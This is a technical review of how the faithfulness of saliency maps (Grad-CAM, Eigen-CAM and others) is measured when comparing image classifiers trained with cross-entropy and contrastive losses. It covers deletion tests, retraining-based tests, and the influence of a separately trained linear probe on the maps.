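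Several papers use a random pixel order as a baseline for the score. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets deletion curves relative to a random order. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compares an ordinary ResNet, a robustly trained one and a Bayesian network, and rescales the results so that a random order always scores 1. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. This has a similar effect if both tests replace missing pixels in the same way, because a random order then produces the same kinds of partly empty image in both tests and scores zero on average. Arrighi and colleagues report neither a random order nor an insertion test.

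### Networks that need less of the image

Neither correction helps if one network relies on fewer features than another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all set to 1. One model has weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1, and the weights are the true contributions, so a perfect attribution exists for each model.

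| Inputs removed, largest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with spread weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Output with concentrated weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The concentrated model's attribution looks more faithful, although both are perfect. Dividing by the starting value and subtracting a random baseline would not remove the difference, because both models start at 1 and a random order gives both an average drop of 0.625.

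Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the best and worst that any order could achieve on that model and input:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}.$$

Pixel-flipping scores can be rescaled so that a perfect attribution scores 1 for every model. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible drop in the model's output was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a drop of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across twelve language models, rescaling often changed which model appeared more faithful but rarely changed the order of attribution methods within a model. The researchers recommend rescaling even for models that differ only in their random seed.

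Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is feasible for about a dozen features at most, so for longer inputs Edin and colleagues build up orders step by step and keep only the best few. Keeping five orders for an image divided into 49 blocks would take about 12,000 runs of the network, which is possible for a sample of images. Searching over individual pixels would take too many runs. The search also uses damaged inputs, so rescaling doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar images.

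This confound matters for the 2026 comparison because the supervised contrastive maps were also the most compact. If those networks base their decisions on smaller regions, they would get lower pixel-flipping scores even if all the networks' maps were equally faithful. Relying on a small region may be useful, but Arrighi and colleagues already measure it as complexity, so their faithfulness and complexity results may partly reflect the same difference.

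### What could explain the gap in the 2026 comparison

Starting confidence alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On ImageNet-S50 with Grad-CAM, the contrastive networks' area was about 0.6 of the cross-entropy networks' area. Because a probability can't exceed 1, starting confidence alone could produce this ratio only if the contrastive networks started at an average confidence of about 0.6 or less, although they classified 86% of the images correctly. If each network's confidence matched its accuracy, the contrastive networks would start at 96% of the cross-entropy level on ImageNet-S50 and at more than 99% on CIFAR10, which would explain only a small part of the difference. But networks can be much less confident than they are accurate, and Arrighi and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities.

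The added probe is one reason to want those figures. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, warn that a change in calibration alone, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, can alter a deletion score. In the earlier "cow" and "horse" example, the linear probe's class scores were 2 and 1, which gives "cow" a probability of 0.73. Doubling all the probe's weights doubles the scores and raises the probability to 0.88. This changes the deletion curve, but the predicted class stays the same, and so does the Grad-CAM map after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. The size of the weights depends on how the probe was trained, and only the contrastive networks had a separately trained probe.

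Eigen-CAM has the same problem, because its deletion curves also depend on the probe. On CIFAR10, the contrastive networks' area was 27% smaller with Grad-CAM and 28% smaller with Eigen-CAM. The two methods choose pixels in very different ways, so these nearly equal gaps are a reason to suspect that most of the difference came from the networks rather than the maps. On ImageNet-S50, the gap was 41% with Grad-CAM and 28% with Eigen-CAM, so the maps may account for more of the difference there.

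The differences in augmentation, optimiser and number of passes could also affect how a network responds to holes in an image. Small crops in particular may teach a network to recognise an object from a fragment. Averaging over five random seeds does not remove these effects, because all five contrastive networks share them.

Lower accuracy could also affect the scores. Hesse and colleagues found that among networks of different designs, the more accurate ones tended to have less faithful maps. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) found that common measures of a map's stability rank attribution methods differently on well-trained and badly trained networks. But accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern in the 2026 comparison, because the triplet networks had both the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-S50 and the largest pixel-flipping area.

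Finally, the result may depend on what replaces the removed pixels, and Arrighi and colleagues don't state what they used. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It replaced the removed pixels with noise, single values, local averages or shuffled pixels, among others, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement. That experiment used one network at a time. Comparing networks adds a further risk, because a network trained on blurred images may be less affected by blurred patches than by black ones.

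None of this proves that the gap is an artefact. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which studies deletion scores for models with structured outputs, lists saturation, masking artefacts and interactions between features as reasons a map may score badly. It adds that showing that the measure itself is wrong would require independent ground truth, which no photograph in the comparison provides.

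### Whether robustness explains the lower area

Arrighi and colleagues caution that it is "not necessarily the case" that cross-entropy maps are less faithful. They base this on earlier findings that contrastively trained networks are better at detecting images unlike their training data. Such networks may therefore make more reliable predictions on damaged images, which would make pixel flipping a better measure of faithfulness for them.

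The result contradicts one version of this explanation. If contrastive networks are more robust, in the sense that they still recognise a cow when parts of the picture are missing, the probability of "cow" should fall more slowly and the area should be larger, but it was smaller. Robustness of this kind therefore cannot have caused the gap. If the contrastive networks do have it, something else, perhaps better maps or more concentrated evidence, must have more than offset it, and the result would be stronger than it looks.

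Detecting an unfamiliar image is a different ability, however. A network that does this well may give every class a low probability when an image has holes in it. The probability of the original class would then fall early whichever pixels were missing, so the area would shrink for any map and would be weak evidence that a particular map is faithful. Such a network resembles the fragile one in the table, even though lower confidence is a reasonable response to a damaged image.

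Flipping pixels in a random order would distinguish these cases. If the contrastive networks recognise damaged images better, their area under the random-order curve should be larger than that of the cross-entropy networks, and if they lose confidence in any damaged image, it should be smaller.

### Retraining on damaged images

Other researchers have tried to make damaged images familiar to the network. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the method of Hooker and colleagues:

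1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from random weights on each copy, five times over.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images damaged in the same way. The lower the accuracy, the better the maps.

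An artificial dataset shows why retraining can help. Only four of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 useless ones first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed constant until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

They then tested 18 ways of computing maps on three collections of photographs. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two methods did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps from noisy copies of an image and averages them, and VarGrad, which computes the variance of the unsquared maps.

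ROAR has its own problems. It tests a newly trained network rather than the one that produced the map, and the new network can learn to use features that the old one ignored. If a cow's head and body are each enough to identify it, removing the head may not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on the head. The new network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed region, such as the bird-shaped hole left when a map follows a bird's outline.

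ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each bird photograph in two ways, without using any information about the network. Networks retrained after randomly scattered pixels were removed still reached 62% accuracy, but those retrained after one random rectangle was removed reached only 5%. Blurring a map therefore tends to improve its score, and did so in 76 of 81 comparisons. Since the blur doesn't use the network, it can't add information about what the network did. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce its distortions, showed the same bias.

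Arrighi and colleagues say they did not use ROAR because it measures accuracy instead of an individual prediction and because it requires retraining. Their experiment would need 150 training runs for Grad-CAM alone, since each of the 30 networks would have to be retrained at five levels of damage. The result would also be hard to interpret, because it would partly measure how well each loss learns from damaged images.

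### Fine-tuning on random damage

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining for each set of maps by fine-tuning the network once on images with random parts removed. Because the removed parts don't depend on any map, they can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method.

The test also removes pixels more gently, taking only a random share of the highest-ranked pixels and never removing more of the image than the fine-tuning did. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 100 and the removal share is one half, the test removes 50 pixels when the map marks 100 as important. When the map marks 400, half would be 200, so the limit applies and the test removes 100. The test then records how much accuracy falls, and repeats this for important regions covering from 5% to 95% of the image.

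To check the method, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into good maps. More noise should make a map worse, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and the order from each test, for Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet. A value of −1 means the test ranks the maps perfectly, and +1 means it ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

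| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Gentle removal without fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The CIFAR-100 results are a reason for caution about the 2026 comparison, which also used Grad-CAM on a ResNet with 32-by-32-pixel images. On CIFAR-100, plain deletion mostly gave the noisier maps better scores, even though all the maps explained the same network. Noise scatters the removed pixels, and scattered holes may disrupt a network more than one solid hole does. F-Fidelity did much better but didn't recover the full order either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ROAR failed because information leaked through the holes and possibly because retraining had convergence problems. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually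 rank methods differently.

Arrighi and colleagues object that fine-tuning isn't always possible. That is true for a finished system that someone else controls, but they trained all 30 networks themselves. The choice of loss is a more serious difficulty. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune with a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which would turn a contrastive backbone partly into a cross-entropy one. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning each backbone with its original loss and then fitting a new probe.

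Fine-tuning also changes the network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) deals with this by explaining the fine-tuned model itself instead of using it as a stand-in for the original. It fine-tunes language models on partly masked text, so masking no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. For images, the random black rectangles that Wilfling and colleagues used in training serve the same purpose.

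### A score for comparing networks

F-Fidelity ranks maps of one network and was not designed to compare networks. Hesse and colleagues designed their measure to do that. They divide an image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the class score falls. They also add up the map's values in each patch. Their measure is the rank correlation between the two lists, so 1 means that the map ranks the patches in the same order as the score drops. If a network's scores all double, every drop doubles too but the order stays the same, so starting confidence and calibration have no direct effect.

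To make the damage familiar, they fine-tune each network on images, half of which have one random patch missing. This took about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92%. The best general-purpose attribution method reached a correlation of only 0.25 on this network. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, reached 0.797 with its built-in maps. Scores were lower for deeper networks, and VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50, which scored higher than a vision transformer. These differences among ordinary classifiers show how much a score can depend on the network, even with the same attribution method.

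The measure has weaknesses too. Deleting single patches misses evidence that appears twice. If either of a cow's two horns is enough for the decision, removing one changes nothing. Sixteen patches are also coarse. If a network relies on only two or three of them, the drops for the others are close to zero and their order is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. The measure may therefore score networks with concentrated evidence too low, whereas pixel flipping favours them. Agreement between the two measures would be more convincing than either result alone.

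A version without fine-tuning would need only 17 runs per image. On a ResNet-50, it ranked attribution methods much as the full version did, with a correlation of 0.89. Nobody seems to have applied either version to the cross-entropy and contrastive networks in the 2026 comparison.

### Controls that would separate the causes

Each control below holds one possible cause fixed.

| Control | Cause it tests |
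|---|---|
| Report the average starting probability and divide the areas by it | Lower confidence before any damage |
| Remove pixels in a random order, with holes shaped like those of the map | General sensitivity to damage |
| Remove pixels from each network's images in the order given by the other network's map | The network as opposed to the map |
| Rescale by the best and worst orders found for 49 blocks | More concentrated evidence |
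| Fit a new linear probe on the frozen cross-entropy backbone | Separate training of the classifier |
| Train cross-entropy networks with the contrastive networks' augmentation, optimiser and number of passes | The training procedure |
| Compare networks at equal accuracy | Differences in accuracy |
| Train all networks with random patches missing, each with its own loss | Unfamiliarity of damaged images |

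The shape of the randomly removed regions matters because pixel-flipping with a Grad-CAM map removes smooth regions. Song and colleagues' results suggest that scattered random pixels would be a poor baseline. A better baseline is the same network's map for a different photograph, which has a typical shape and usually covers the centre but does not depend on the image being tested.

The most direct test is to swap the two networks' maps. If the contrastive network has the smaller area under the pixel-flipping curve with its own map, and still has it when pixels are removed in the order given by the cross-entropy map, then most of the gap comes from the network. If the contrastive map gives the smaller area on both networks, it better identifies the pixels both networks use. The result may also be mixed, because the two networks may rely on different parts of the same object.

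The new probe would give the cross-entropy backbone a classifier trained the same way as the contrastive networks' classifiers. If the backbone's pixel-flipping area then moved towards those of the contrastive networks, the classifier would account for part of the gap. Fitting a probe takes little computing, and the first four controls need no training. Only the last three would require new networks, and the equal-accuracy control could instead use versions saved earlier in training.

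## How much of the map comes from the added classifier

Changing the added classifier, or probe, can change a saliency map even when every prediction stays the same. A map that explains the probe's class scores might therefore reflect the probe more than the contrastive model.

### Different maps from identical predictions

Suppose a photograph produces a 2 by 2 feature map with two channels. Channel 1 has the value 8 at the top left, channel 2 has the value 4 at the bottom right, and all other entries are zero, so the channel averages are 2 and 1. A probe has the weights (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "cat". The table shows the effect of adding the same vector to both sets of weights.

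| Vector added | "Dog" weights | "Cat" weights | Scores, dog and cat | Probability of dog | "Dog" map, top left | "Dog" map, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−3, 1) | −3 and −5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The three probes give the same probabilities for every photograph, but the Grad-CAM map for "dog" highlights one corner, both corners or nothing, depending on the probe. Adding a vector $v$ to every class's weights changes every class score by the same amount, $\sum_k v_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is the average of channel $k$. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. However, the added vector also adds $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k v_k A^k$ to the map before the ReLU. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked numerically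 that the probabilities stay the same, using 100 random changes of this kind combined with changes of coordinates. The probabilities moved by at most $3.4 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

This freedom is large because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels but only 49 positions in its last feature map for a standard ImageNet photograph. If the channels' patterns are varied enough, some vector $v$ will add any desired pattern to the map of one photograph. But the same vector applies to all photographs, so one can't choose the pattern separately for each.

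Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 classifier more drastically. They added ten times the total activation in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer to every class score. In their examples, the Grad-CAM maps for a football, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner of the image, while the network's output probabilities stayed the same. A linear probe on averaged features couldn't move every map to the same corner like this, because averaging discards the features' positions.

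Networks trained with cross-entropy from the start have the same freedom. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding any function of the image to all class scores leaves the loss unchanged, and concludes that an individual score and its gradient are meaningless on their own. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) adds that training does not push a classifier to relate such shifts systematically to image features. The problem is therefore not specific to an added probe, though the probe's shared vector may differ from that of a jointly trained layer.

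The optimiser determines which of the equivalent probes training reaches. For one image, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,z$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the class weights at its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. The Adam optimiser can let the sum drift because it rescales each weight's step separately.

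A simple correction is to subtract the average of all the classes' weights from each class's weights, which turns all three probes in the table into the first one. Explaining the difference between two class scores or the softmax probability also removes the shared vector. In Lerma and Lucas's experiment, maps computed from the probabilities didn't change. Arrighi and colleagues explain the score before the softmax, which the shared vector affects.

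### Changing how the probe is trained

Equivalent probes show what could go wrong, but not how much real probes differ. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested this by freezing a backbone, training different probes on it and comparing the maps. Their ResNet-50 backbones came from five kinds of training:

- MoCov2, a self-supervised contrastive method
- BYOL and DINO, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself
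- CLIP, trained on images and captions
- ordinary supervised training

They trained one linear probe on each backbone with cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BCE} = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log \sigma(s_c) + (1-y_c)\log(1-\sigma(s_c))\,\big].$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score $s_c$ into a probability independently of the other classes. Raising all the scores together increases the loss on the absent classes, so the loss now constrains the shared vector.

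Their main measure, the grid pointing game, joins nine photographs of different classes into a 3 by 3 grid. For each class, it computes the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photograph, and averages the results over 500 grids. An evenly spread map would score 11%. These are the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation:

| Backbone | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
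|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Supervised | 9% | 32% |

The probes' accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on the three self-supervised backbones and rising by 0.1 on the supervised one. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images, also gave better-placed maps with binary cross-entropy on all the backbones. Gairola and colleagues found the same with B-cos networks, whose layers push weights to align with their inputs. On a supervised B-cos network, the built-in maps' score rose from 15% to 87%.

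Grad-CAM, the method that matters most for the 2026 comparison, was an exception. Its score rose from 16% to 42% on the supervised ResNet-50 but didn't improve consistently on the self-supervised networks. Binary cross-entropy made its maps much less compact for two of these networks, raising their entropy by 1.13 for MoCov2 and 1.61 for BYOL, and much more compact for DINO, lowering it by 2.94. If these figures use natural logarithms, a drop of 2.94 means a map spread over about a twentieth as many pixels. In the experiment by Arrighi and colleagues, the supervised contrastive networks' Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet-S50 had an entropy only 0.50 lower than the cross-entropy networks' maps. The two experiments used different images and processing, but changing the probe can evidently shift entropy by more than that.

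The probe can't explain every difference in compactness, because the supervised contrastive networks also had more compact maps under Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the probe. But this doesn't show how much of the Grad-CAM gap comes from the probe, because Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM weight the channels very differently.

### What the probe experiments leave open

The quality of the maps depends on how both the probe and the backbone were trained. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the probe's training matters more, but their results don't support this in general. With layer-wise relevance propagation, changing the probe's loss moved a backbone's score by at most 40 percentage points, while the supervised and DINO backbones were 60 points apart even when both had binary cross-entropy probes. The conclusion fits the B-cos networks better. Changing the probe's loss moved the scores of their built-in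 maps by 28 to 72 points, while the backbones differed by only 16 points with binary cross-entropy probes.

The Rollout method serves as an accidental control in their vision transformer results. It multiplies the attention matrices inside the backbone, so changing the probe shouldn't change its maps, but its grid score still rose by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points with binary cross-entropy. One possible reason is that they built the grids from the photographs each model classified most confidently, so the two probes may have been tested on different grids. Small gains, such as the 1.8 and 2.4 points that ScoreCAM gained on MoCov2 and BYOL, are therefore weak evidence. Gains of 30 or 40 points are much too large to explain this way.

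The cause of the large gains is less certain. Gairola and colleagues suggest that the shared vector is responsible, and they show two equivalent probes whose maps for a bighorn sheep score 65.7% and 11.9%. They also trained the probes with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing pulled the shared vector towards zero. But binary cross-entropy also changes how strongly each training image affects each class. Subtracting the average weights from the cross-entropy probes and redrawing the maps would separate the two effects. If the shared vector were the main cause, most of the improvement should appear without any retraining.

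The maps also depend on the probe's complexity. Replacing linear probes with three-layer B-cos probes raised the grid score for Integrated Gradients from 69% to 83% on MoCov2 and from 70% to 89% on DINO, and it also raised accuracy. Ordinary multi-layer probes raised accuracy too, but they often lowered the grid score on ImageNet, so a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily produce better-placed maps.

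The grid score also measures whether a map separates the classes, not whether it is faithful. Gairola and colleagues ran a further test in which they removed the least important pixels first. For ordinary backbones, predictions were consistently more stable with binary cross-entropy when layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the pixels, but results with other attribution methods were mixed. These tests also compare two classifiers whose probabilities may respond differently to missing pixels, so they have the same weakness as comparisons between networks.

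Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, trained a second classifier with sigmoid outputs beside a frozen softmax one and used the sigmoid classifier only to make the maps. They multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the class score fell. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 46% to 19% on bird photographs and from 30% to 4% on cars. But they also changed the formula to discard negative channel weights before adding up the channels, whereas Grad-CAM discards negative values afterwards. This change can make a map broader, which leaves more of the image visible, so the score may fall less even if the map is no more accurate. The drop also didn't shrink in every test, and with plain CAM on VGG-16 it grew from 31% to 44% on cars.

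None of the backbones that Gairola and colleagues describe was trained with a supervised contrastive or triplet loss. Like models trained with those losses, their supervised backbone uses labels and MoCov2 uses comparisons, but neither result necessarily applies to such models. The size of the probe's effect on them is still unknown.

Gairola and colleagues themselves offer a partial defence of probes. They argue that a linear probe only takes weighted sums of frozen features, so its explanations must reflect what the backbone has learned. This is true of which patterns can appear in the map, since the probe can't highlight a texture that no channel detects. But the probe's weights determine how those patterns are combined, and the equivalent probes above show that different weights can change the map greatly without changing the predictions.

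### Whether class maps differ between classes

A vector added to every class's weights adds the same pattern to every class's map. In the first example, adding (0, 10) gives "dog" the weights (1, 9) and "cat" the weights (−1, 11). Both maps then peak at the bottom right, although the model distinguishes the two classes exactly as before.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often maps for competing classes coincide in ordinary classifiers. For each image, they drew maps for the two most probable classes and measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the maps had in common. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. The table shows where the test found a median below 50% for networks trained on ImageNet. AblationCAM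 and ScoreCAM are further variants of Grad-CAM, and CASE is the paper's own method.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AblationCAM | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| ScoreCAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
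| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Excluding CASE, the methods failed on 10 of the 20 combinations with DenseNet's last convolution and on 14 with its last normalisation layer. The second count is fairer because the last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier uses, so its maps omit most of the evidence. This also undermines Williamson and colleagues' explanation that DenseNet does well because fewer than 20 channels in the layer are active, since fewer than 20 out of 32 isn't necessarily sparse.

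The test is demanding because the two most probable classes are often similar, such as a green lizard and an American chameleon, and the evidence for both may lie on the same head. It is also lenient, because two maps pass even if they share 40% of their brightest pixels, whereas two random selections would share about 5%. Williamson and colleagues mainly report p-values, so the overlap remains unclear for most networks.

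To reduce the overlap, CASE removes the part of a class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the classes most often confused with it. Removing the top pixels in CASE's maps lowered confidence about as much as removing those in Grad-CAM's on all four networks, for example by 0.141 against 0.136 on ResNet-50. For a linear probe, though, removing this part of the gradient isn't the same as removing the shared vector. In the first example, the weights for "dog" and "cat" point in exactly opposite directions, so CASE would remove everything and return a blank map for "dog". Subtracting one class's weights from the other's avoids this.

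These were ordinary classifiers without a separately trained probe, so explaining class scores in general risks producing nearly identical maps for two classes. Arrighi and colleagues compared the predicted class with a randomly chosen one, which is usually easier to distinguish from it than the closest competing class.

### Why a probe may recover the contrastive geometry

The best reply on behalf of the probe is that its weights needn't be arbitrary, because they depend on where the backbone places the training images. Suppose the probe is trained to the minimum of the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_c\|w_c\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

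$$w_c = \frac{1}{2\lambda N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_{nc} - p_{nc})\, z_n,$$

where $z_n$ is the feature vector of training image $n$, and $p_{nc}$ and $y_{nc}$ are the values of $p_c$ and $y_c$ for that image. Images of class $c$ enter with the positive factor $1-p_{nc}$ and all others with the negative factor $-p_{nc}$. If the probe's constants carry no penalty, the positive and negative factors balance exactly. The weights for "cow" then point from a weighted average of the other images to a weighted average of the cows.

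This is close to the corpus-minus-foil direction of Lin and colleagues, with cows as the corpus and the other images as the foil. The probe gives more weight to images it fits poorly, while Lin and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1 and then weight all examples equally. The penalised probe also has no vector shared by all the classes, because each image's factors add up to zero across them.

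In theory, the remaining differences disappear if training reaches the minimum of the supervised contrastive loss. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens only when all training images of a class share one embedding (class collapse) and the class embeddings are spread evenly around the origin. With three classes, the embeddings form an equilateral triangle. With $K$ classes and embeddings of length 1, the inner product of any two class embeddings is $-1/(K-1)$.

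Let $m_c$ be the common embedding of class $c$. All classes are now equally difficult, so the probe gives every training image the same probability $p$ for its own class and divides the rest equally among the others. The formula for the weights becomes

$$w_c = \frac{1-p}{2\lambda K}\Big(m_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{d\neq c} m_d\Big).$$

The term in brackets equals the mean of the corpus minus the mean of the foil. So for any altered image, the class score is a positive constant times the corpus-minus-foil target, plus another constant. An attribution method such as Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same map for the score and the target after rescaling.

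For example, let three classes lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let the probe's weights be five times these vectors. If masking part of an image moves its embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), the first class's score falls from 4 to 3. The embedding's mean similarity to the corpus minus its mean similarity to the other two classes falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Both fall by a quarter, so a method that hides parts of the image would give the masked part the same relative importance with either target.

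### When the agreement should hold

The theorem assumes the same number of images in each class, embeddings of equal length and a network flexible enough to place each training image anywhere. For $K$ classes, the embedding also needs at least $K-1$ coordinates. A projection head with 128 outputs can therefore spread the ten classes of CIFAR10 or the 50 of ImageNet-S50 evenly, but not the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet. The theorem doesn't cover the triplet loss, which reaches zero once every triplet meets the margin, so minimizing it doesn't require collapse or an even spread.

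The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The loss arranges the output of the projection head, but the usual probe uses the backbone's pooled features, which may not have collapsed. Graf and colleagues avoided this difference by removing the head and applying the loss directly to the 512 features of a ResNet-18, scaled to a fixed length. Even then, the features couldn't reach the ideal arrangement, because ten evenly spread classes need inner products of −1/9 and the final ReLU removes negative entries, which keeps inner products at zero or above.

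The agreement can still hold despite this limitation. If the classes collapse to points of equal length at right angles to each other, they are still equally difficult, and the formula for the probe's weights still applies. But the foil becomes necessary. When the class points are spread evenly around the origin, they sum to zero, so a balanced random foil contributes nothing and similarity to the corpus alone gives the same map. With non-negative features they don't sum to zero, so leaving out the foil adds the same vector to every class's direction, as in the softmax example. This can change the map without changing which class is most similar.

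The agreement can also hold without full collapse. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) study a mixture of the supervised loss and a self-supervised one, which keeps images of the same class apart. They prove that the arrangements that minimize this loss range from fully collapsed classes to equal distances between all images, depending on the mixture and other settings. As long as the classes remain distinct, symmetry makes all images equally difficult for the probe, so its weights still follow the class means. Without full collapse, however, similarity to the original image would give a different map, because individual cows would no longer share an embedding. The proof requires nearly as many coordinates as training images, far more than real networks have, but Lee and colleagues report that their predictions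 also held in experiments with fewer.

Real networks only approach these arrangements. On CIFAR10, Graf and colleagues measured a supervised contrastive loss of 824.73, close to the theoretical minimum of 824.49. The contrastive network's training images lay closer to their class means than those of a cross-entropy network, and the means were more evenly spread. But a near-minimal loss on training images doesn't guarantee that new images, or images with holes in them, will be arranged the same way. Graf and colleagues also prove that cross-entropy has the same ideal arrangement when embedding lengths are limited. The reply therefore supports using class scores for both kinds of network, and is no reason to expect better maps from the contrastive one.

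With embeddings scaled to length 1, Grad-CAM would give an image exactly at its class point a blank map for both targets, for the same reason as with cosine self-similarity. A comparison should therefore use unscaled features or a method that alters the image.

### Measuring the agreement

The quickest check, which requires no maps, is to compute the cosine between each class's probe weights and its mean feature vector, after subtracting the average weights across classes from the weights and the overall feature mean from the class mean. A value near 1 would mean that the probe's weights are closely aligned with the class means. Graf and colleagues measured the angles between class means, between class weights, and between images and their own class mean, but not between a class's weights and its mean.

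A second check would correlate the map for the class score with the map for similarity to a corpus of that class minus similarity to a foil, using the same test images, backbone features and attribution method for both. Two smooth maps centred on the same animal will correlate even if they explain different things, so the result needs reference values. Maps for a competing class could provide a low one, and maps from two probes trained with different random seeds a high one. If the probe and corpus maps correlated about as strongly as the maps from the two probes, the choice between probe and corpus would hardly matter for that model. Repeating the corpus map with the projection head's output would show how much the map changes between the layer where the loss acts and the layer the probe uses.
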